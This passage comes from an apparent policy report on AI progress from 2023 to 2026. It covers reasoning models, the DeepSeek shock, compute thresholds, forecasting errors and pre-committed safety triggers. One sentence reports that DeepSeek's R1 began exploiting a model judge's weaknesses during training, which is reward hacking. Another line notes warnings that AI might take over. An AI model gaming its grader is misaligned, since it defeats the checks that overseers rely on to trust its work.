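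There is little sign that concern about extinction crowded out work on present harms in the United States or Europe. Biden's order dealt at length with discrimination, employment and privacy, and most of the European act still concerned particular uses of AI, including the bans and high-risk categories that Nature's editors wanted. The critics' case is strongest in Britain. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter to Sunak that the Bletchley summit had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, a tenth of the initial sum for testing frontier models.

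Even there, it is hard to show that one caused the other, because the government was already reluctant to regulate present harms when almost nobody in it was talking about extinction. Ministers favored voluntary measures as early as July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In the white paper of March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, they put off a new legal duty for regulators, which they expected to introduce later.

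## Reasoning models, DeepSeek and the policy reversals of 2024 and 2025

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and announced a much stronger successor, o3, on December 20. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model comparable to o1, and American technology shares fell sharply the following week. That same winter, Donald Trump revoked the 2023 American executive order on AI safety. By June 2025, the British and American safety institutes had both dropped the word "safety" from their names. Several of these government decisions had earlier and more political causes, although their timing makes them look like responses to the technology.

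### How a reasoning model learns

Earlier language models got most of their ability from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They could write out the steps of a solution if asked, but they were largely imitating how people write solutions. OpenAI trained o1 to produce better steps. OpenAI published few details, so the best public description of the method comes from DeepSeek.

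Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with an ordinary pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code against a set of tests, and rewarded correct results. It also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. Nobody graded the reasoning, and the first version, R1-Zero, had no examples of good reasoning to copy.

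The training made a response more likely in future if it had earned more than the others in its group. The size of the adjustment depended on a quantity called the advantage,

*A* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*,

where *r* is the response's reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose four responses are right and earn 1, and 12 are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

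R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this, each with 32 problems. Its score on the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches when one failed. The researchers also noticed that it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

A reasoning model can also do better if it uses more computation to answer. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. It solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. A version with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem,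 it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

GPT-4o had solved 12% of the same AIME problems. In simulated programming contests, it did better than 11% of human competitors, and o1 did better than 89%. On a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4o scored 51% and o1 scored 77%, which was higher than the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison. But people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some ordinary writing tasks. A likely reason, given by Guo and colleagues, is that no program can reliably check whether writing is good. When they used another model as the judge for too long, R1 began to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

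### The slowdown debate

Two months after o1-preview came out, the main story in the technology press was that AI progress was slowing. The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had leveled off. Gary Marcus, who had criticized GPT-3 in 2020, wrote that his prediction of diminishing returns had come true.

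Others doubted the basic design of language models. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from the Brussels think tank CFG, names Yann LeCun and François Chollet among the experts who thought these models might be close to their limits. Critics argued that the models relied on statistical correlations and could not adapt to new situations.

Chollet had designed a test of that last ability in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI shows a few colored grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Even o1 got only modest scores when ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated it.

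In December, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities." According to CFG, OpenAI's newest models also raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%.

There were good reasons to be cautious about the ARC result. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. At prices ARC Prize used later, o3 cost about $26 a puzzle on the cheaper setting and about $4,560 on the expensive one, while a person would do one for about $5. A combination of much cheaper programs from a public competition had reached 81% on another set of the puzzles. ARC Prize did not consider o3 to be AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. The version OpenAI released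 in April 2025 was also different from the one tested.

The people who reported a slowdown were probably right about pre-training. ARC Prize agreed that adding computing power to GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results. But the people reporting a slowdown were wrong to treat pre-training as the only source of progress, because OpenAI had already published a graph showing a second one. Anyone who read the September announcement carefully had reason to expect another jump, though probably not one this large within three months.

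### Why compute thresholds stopped working well

A compute threshold subjects a model to rules based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Biden's order set one at 10^26 FLOP and the European AI Act set one at 10^25. The main advantage is that a developer can estimate the number before training begins, when there is no model to test.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. Two of them go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. The total is therefore about

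*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both figures. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is divided into many specialized parts and uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, so only those count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

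That is a third of the European threshold, a thirtieth of the American one, and about a sixth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to GPT-4o's.

V3 fell below both thresholds because DeepSeek had trained it efficiently, and reinforcement learning then greatly improved its abilities with very little extra computation. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million responses during its training. Even at the maximum length, these would have contained about 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the number V3 was trained on. Reinforcement learning took only a few percent of V3's computation, even including the computation used to generate the responses. When Nature published the study in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000, roughly 5% of the cost of V3.

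The thresholds also don't count computation used to answer questions. The same o3 scored 75.7% or 87.5% depending on how much the testers spent on that computation, and a regulator who knew only its training compute could not have told the two cases apart. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the responses of another, usually larger model, makes the problem worse. DeepSeek used R1's responses to teach reasoning to several small models, and V3 had learned from an early version of R1.

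The European Commission addressed some of this in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers must count the computation used for reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. They must also count the computation used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. But developers may leave out the computation used to train the parent model in distillation, so a small model that has learned from a much larger one still counts as small. The act's definition also covers only work done before deployment.

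The rules for modifying someone else's model leave a similar gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that repeated R1-Zero's training on someone else's model would use a small fraction of that.

Legally, the heavier duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model belongs in that group, which its developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It could plausibly have designated R1 had the rules been in force in January 2025. But the Commission has to decide to designate each such model, usually after it is already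 available, whereas the threshold was supposed to work automatically.

By 2026 the 10^25 threshold was also catching too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and European governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned to review the threshold that year but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. That looks like the wrong order, because better measures of capability would help more than a new threshold. A higher threshold would spare ordinary models but miss more efficient ones like V3, while a lower one would catch those efficient models along with more ordinary ones.

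The problem was still unresolved when the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the United States, California's law on frontier models, signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold. The law counts later reinforcement learning toward the total and directs state officials to review the definition every year.

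### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download its weights. Within a week, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. Much of the alarm came from a claim that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for less than $6 million.

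That figure was a month old and referred to V3, not R1. In December DeepSeek had reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said explicitly in the report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also named the R1 models there, and had released a public preview of R1 in November.

DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20 let anyone download, for the first time, a model about as good as o1, along with a description of how to make one. DeepSeek also showed users R1's reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's, partly for competitive reasons. Experts already knew from o1 that a model could perform at this level, so R1 was mostly an impact surprise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that week that V3 was the more important innovation and should have caught people's attention a month earlier.

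Investors had some reason to reconsider, because DeepSeek was evidently only months behind despite American export controls meant to hold Chinese companies back. But DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and reasoning models need more computation for every answer, so it was far from clear that demand for chips would fall.

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. The leaders of the House committee on China asked for tighter chip controls, and Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning almost all cooperation with China on AI. Trump had revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, a week before the panic. On January 27, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 proved the revocation right, because the order had held back American companies while China did nothing similar.

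European officials responded partly through privacy law. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot on January 30 because the company had not adequately explained how it used personal data, and regulators in France and Ireland sent it questions. Some politicians were also encouraged, because a cheap model from a little-known company suggested that Europe could still catch up. At the Paris summit in February, Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, the longer report behind the policymakers' guide, describes this plan as a response to American spending, especially Stargate. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers, six days before Nvidia's shares fell.

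### The reversals of 2025

| Date | Technology | Government |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | | Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's order |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| February 11, 2025 | | US and Britain decline to sign the Paris declaration |
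| February 14, 2025 | | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute |
| June 3, 2025 | | US renames its AI Safety Institute |
| November 19, 2025 | | European Commission proposes delaying part of the AI Act |

The Republicans had decided to repeal Biden's order before any reasoning model was on sale, objecting in their platform that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. In his replacement order of January 23, Trump called for American dominance in AI and for systems free of "ideological bias." The White House argued that Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome for companies. This is hard to believe of the reporting rules, which cost companies very little, but the order also contained many other provisions.

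France called its Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Like LeCun in 2023, he suspected large companies of seeking safety rules for their own benefit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

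Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the center's tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and told it to assess foreign models as well. In September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

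European officials cited competitiveness and delays as reasons to relax AI rules in 2025. In February, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability law because it saw no prospect of agreement. In November, it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, in some cases until 2028, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

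None of these governments argued that AI had turned out less capable than people feared in 2023, and they had been told the opposite. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel under Yoshua Bengio prepared for the Paris summit, came out on January 29. After the panel finished writing on December 5, Bengio added a note about o3, warning that progress might stay fast or even speed up.

DeepSeek gave Vance's side a better argument than it had in 2024. If a Chinese company is a few months behind, a rule that slows American developers by a year makes the United States lose its lead and may do little for safety. But this argument applies only to rules that cause long delays, and reporting a test result doesn't slow anyone by a year. The renamings did limited harm, because both institutes kept testing models for the most dangerous abilities. Given the evidence available in January 2025, revoking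 the reporting rules without replacing them was an underreaction, because the government gave up an inexpensive source of information a month after o3 was announced. Trump could have removed the parts of the order he considered ideological and kept the reporting rules.

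## How far forecasts missed, measured against predictions made in advance

People who call an AI result surprising have rarely written down beforehand what they expected. Without a dated, numerical forecast, it is hard to tell whether the result really surprised them or they misremember their expectations. Since 2021, several groups have collected dated forecasts of AI progress and scored them. Most forecasters, including people with excellent records on other subjects, expected AI to improve more slowly on tests than it did. Some well-known predictions about jobs and products have instead overestimated the pace of change.

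### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests for each June from 2022 to 2025. They included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of MATH, and the central forecast for June 30, 2022, was 12.7%.

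The result on MATH was 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). Forecasters had expected scores to pass 50% only by June 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt as too fast. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. By the start of 2025 the MATH record was 94.8%, the figure used to settle the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) on the forecasting site Metaculus.

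The forecasters were unlucky that the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give. But Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought the result would very probably have fallen outside his range even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. That forecast had no such limit, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was around its 75th percentile for 2026.

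Another of the four tests measured AI's reliability on images altered to fool it. Progress on this test was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected, although they had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which produced the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%, also included short-term questions. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on the AI questions.

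| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A low probability for one event proves little, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Comparing the two groups is more useful. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but multiplying is valid only if the questions were independent. Better language models raised all four results, so the evidence is probably much weaker than that.

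The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected them to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the scores can't show whose extinction estimate to trust.

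### How large were the errors?

Percentage points exaggerate some errors and hide others. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists his failure to appreciate this among the reasons that his own forecasts were too low. One remedy is to convert each score *s* to log-odds,

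*L*(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)),

and compare the progress that occurred with the progress people expected. If the score starts at *a*, the forecast is *f* and the outcome is *b*, the ratio is

*R* = (*L*(*b*) − *L*(*a*))/(*L*(*f*) − *L*(*a*)).

An *R* of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and an *R* of 2 means there was twice as much progress as expected. For MATH in 2022, the forecasters expected a gain of 0.67 and the actual gain was 2.61, so *R* was about 3.9.

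The same calculation works for the 421-person survey scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Start | Forecast | Outcome | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 to 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 3.9 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
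| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

The forecasts for 2025 were much better. The respondents were mostly AI enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and some of them already knew o3's scores. They did worse on the effects of AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the total was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high," which it did. They overestimated public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

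Some forecasters still underestimated AI progress after they knew about reasoning models. In August 2025, Todd joined another Forecasting Research Institute panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

### Survey dates that moved

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening. AI Impacts, a research group, has put such questions to people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2060. By the 2023 survey, about a year later, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out and the median date was 2047.

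The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the new evidence did. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date by which machines could fully take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the median of 2047 for every task. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The median date from such a survey is therefore a poor guide to when a government has to be ready, although a large change between editions does show that researchers' opinions are moving.

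In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy."

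Some recent forecasts still put major AI milestones decades away. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on an April and May poll that asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Because AI must succeed in every such occupation, a single one where it lags could delay the date by decades, and respondents might well expect dramatic changes before then.

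### Time horizons and freelance work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a way that doesn't run out as quickly as a test with a maximum score. It records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

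*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it doubled every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Instead, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

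According to the blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original 2025 report mentioned that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, every three to five months, but that estimate rested on only six data points. Doubling every four months would have led to a horizon of 32 hours by November 2026, much closer to the result than seven hours. Six points were a weak basis for a central forecast, but they were enough to make the faster trend a serious possibility.

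The measurements are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that errors in the human completion times could justify cutting the best models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave a horizon of about 11 hours. A bigger limitation is that the horizons are mostly measured on tasks a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

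The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It contains 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

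The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes to the test. For the July test, the evaluators added a second agent that played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for its competitors. According to the Chinese article, the time a project took a human did not predict how hard it was for AI, so METR's 27-hour figure is not a sound basis for estimating how much freelance work a model can do.

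A model can succeed at a large share of tasks and still fall short of replacing a worker. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and research planning, and the best two scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for an employee.

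### Predictions that came too early

In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. More than a year later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact on the American labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the early part of Amodei's range has passed without anything like the increase he described. His prediction could still come true, because the five years run until 2030, and researchers disagree about whether young people in the jobs most exposed to AI are already worse off. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that clients were changing what they hired freelancers for,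 with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

Two older forecasts have since failed. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla didn't begin a paid service until June 2025, when it started a small one in one city.

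A trial that METR ran in early 2025 is a cleaner test of beliefs about productivity because people made their predictions in advance. Sixteen experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut the time they needed for their tasks by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning expected a cut of nearly 40%. The tools available then made the programmers 19% slower. The sample was small, the programmers knew their projects very well, and much better tools have come out since, so the trial is weak evidence about programming in late 2026. But nearly everyone wrongly expected a speedup, and the programmers still thought afterwards that AI had sped them up.

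The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems automating AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd's similar rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take between six and 18 months.

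### Is there a pattern?

In many of these cases, forecasts were too low on benchmarks or too high on economic effects, but there are exceptions. Forecasters greatly underestimated the labs' revenue, which is an economic effect, and Todd says most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. The overestimates of job losses came mainly from prominent individuals.

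The errors may have more to do with who has to change. Forecasters seem to have underestimated the speed of changes that a lab controls and overestimated the speed of those that depend on many other people. A company can raise a test score by training a better model, and its revenue can grow quickly because customers need only subscribe. Employment changes much more slowly because employers have to reorganize work, and robotaxis also need the trust of regulators and the public. This is a rough rule drawn from a few dozen forecasts, and the sample may be skewed because organizers tend to choose tests on which AI is about to improve.

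Sudden leaps may also be less common in ordinary work than on famous tests. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well AI did more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. Performance mostly rose gradually across many tasks at once. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If AI performance on ordinary work does follow such a trend, an agency could forecast it fairly cheaply.

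### The revisions of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice the earlier rate (range: 1.3 to three times) and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

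Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's estimate implied. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause.

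Others revised their views that month. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, said that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed these changes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He thought the new dates were closer to the truth but worried that some people were overreacting. He also complained that people should have changed their views months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly that their research was accelerating.

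An outcome with a probability below 4% is a good reason to change a model. But METR's estimate covers one company, its range starts at only 1.3, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The forecast has also shifted before. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo brought forward his date for fully automated coding by more than a year after three months of new data. These dates will probably move again, possibly later.

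### Would better forecasts have changed any decision?

A better forecast changes a decision only if it moves the probability across *C*/(*C* + *L*), the threshold above which acting is worthwhile. For inexpensive precautions, the forecasts were usually good enough. A small government team for testing models was worth having at a probability of about 0.1%, and even the superforecasters' poor estimate for Olympiad gold was 23 times that. The British government promised horizon scanning for AGI in 2021 and then had nothing to report, and a more accurate date would hardly have fixed that.

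Better forecasts could have helped more with decisions that were expensive or hard to reverse. OpenAI would presumably have prepared more servers if its staff had correctly guessed the size of ChatGPT's audience. The officials who wrote the 2023 compute thresholds needed to know that developers would soon improve models greatly with little extra training. They could not have learned this from even a perfect forecast of MATH scores, because contestants predicted only the scores and not what would raise them.

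Officials in late 2026 have to deal with forecasts two decades apart. They don't have to choose one. Suppose an official gives the AI Futures Project only one chance in ten of being right and assumes that otherwise nothing of the kind will happen before 2028. Taking the bottom of the group's range, the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work by then is

0.1 × 0.35 = 3.5%.

That probability is above 2%, the threshold for acting when the avoidable loss is 50 times the cost of a needless response. It would justify preparing emergency powers or hiring more testers, if those steps would reduce the damage. A long halt to AI development costs far more, so the same official would need a higher probability or good evidence that the halt would prevent a very large loss.

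## Triggers fixed in advance and decisions left to judgment, 2023 to early 2026

People who can't predict when AI will become dangerous can still decide beforehand what to do if it does. They can set a pre-committed trigger, a condition written in advance that requires a stated action once it is met, or they can rely on discretionary judgment and decide after the surprise. Anthropic published the first triggers for a frontier lab's own models in September 2023. Other labs followed, and California and New York later built laws around such policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its policy, a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

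### The argument for rules and the argument for judgment

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic case for rules in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, a dam is the best way to protect them, and a government that decides each case on its merits will pay for one. People expect this, so they build. Kydland and Prescott called such a plan time-inconsistent because it stops being the best choice when the time comes, even though the government has the same goals and has learned nothing new. A law against building on the flood plain solves the problem, provided later officials can't easily repeal it.

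A lab's leaders may sincerely intend to stop if a model turns out to be dangerous, but by the time they find out, they have paid for the training run, customers are waiting, and a competitor is about to release something similar. Competitors who expect the lab to carry on also have less reason to slow down.

The case for judgment is that the people who write a rule know less than the people who later apply it. When Anthropic wrote its policy in 2023, language models were essentially chatbots, and by 2026 they could browse the web and operate computers. A rule also needs a measurable condition, which may be a poor match for the danger. People using judgment can consider evidence that the rule's author never thought of, but they can also justify what they already wanted to do.

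### Bank capital and influenza phases

In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover. Many took bigger risks, and the cleanup cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. In 1991 Congress took much of the choice away from regulators with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund have to. An undercapitalized bank has to limit its growth and submit a plan for rebuilding its capital. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days.

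Prompt corrective action did not prevent heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2011 that capital lagged behind other signs of trouble. A bank can report healthy capital until it admits that its borrowers won't repay, and by then much of the money is gone. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized on March 9, 2023, the day depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion. Accounting rules had let it exclude about $15 billion of bond losses from its capital.

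Leaving decisions to regulators' judgment had not worked much better. The auditors found that examiners had identified problems at many banks well before they failed, but that regulators had acted on them inconsistently. Officials also distorted the measurement. In May 2008 a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let the California lender IndyMac count an $18 million payment from its parent company as if it had arrived in March. This kept IndyMac in the top category, but the lender failed in July.

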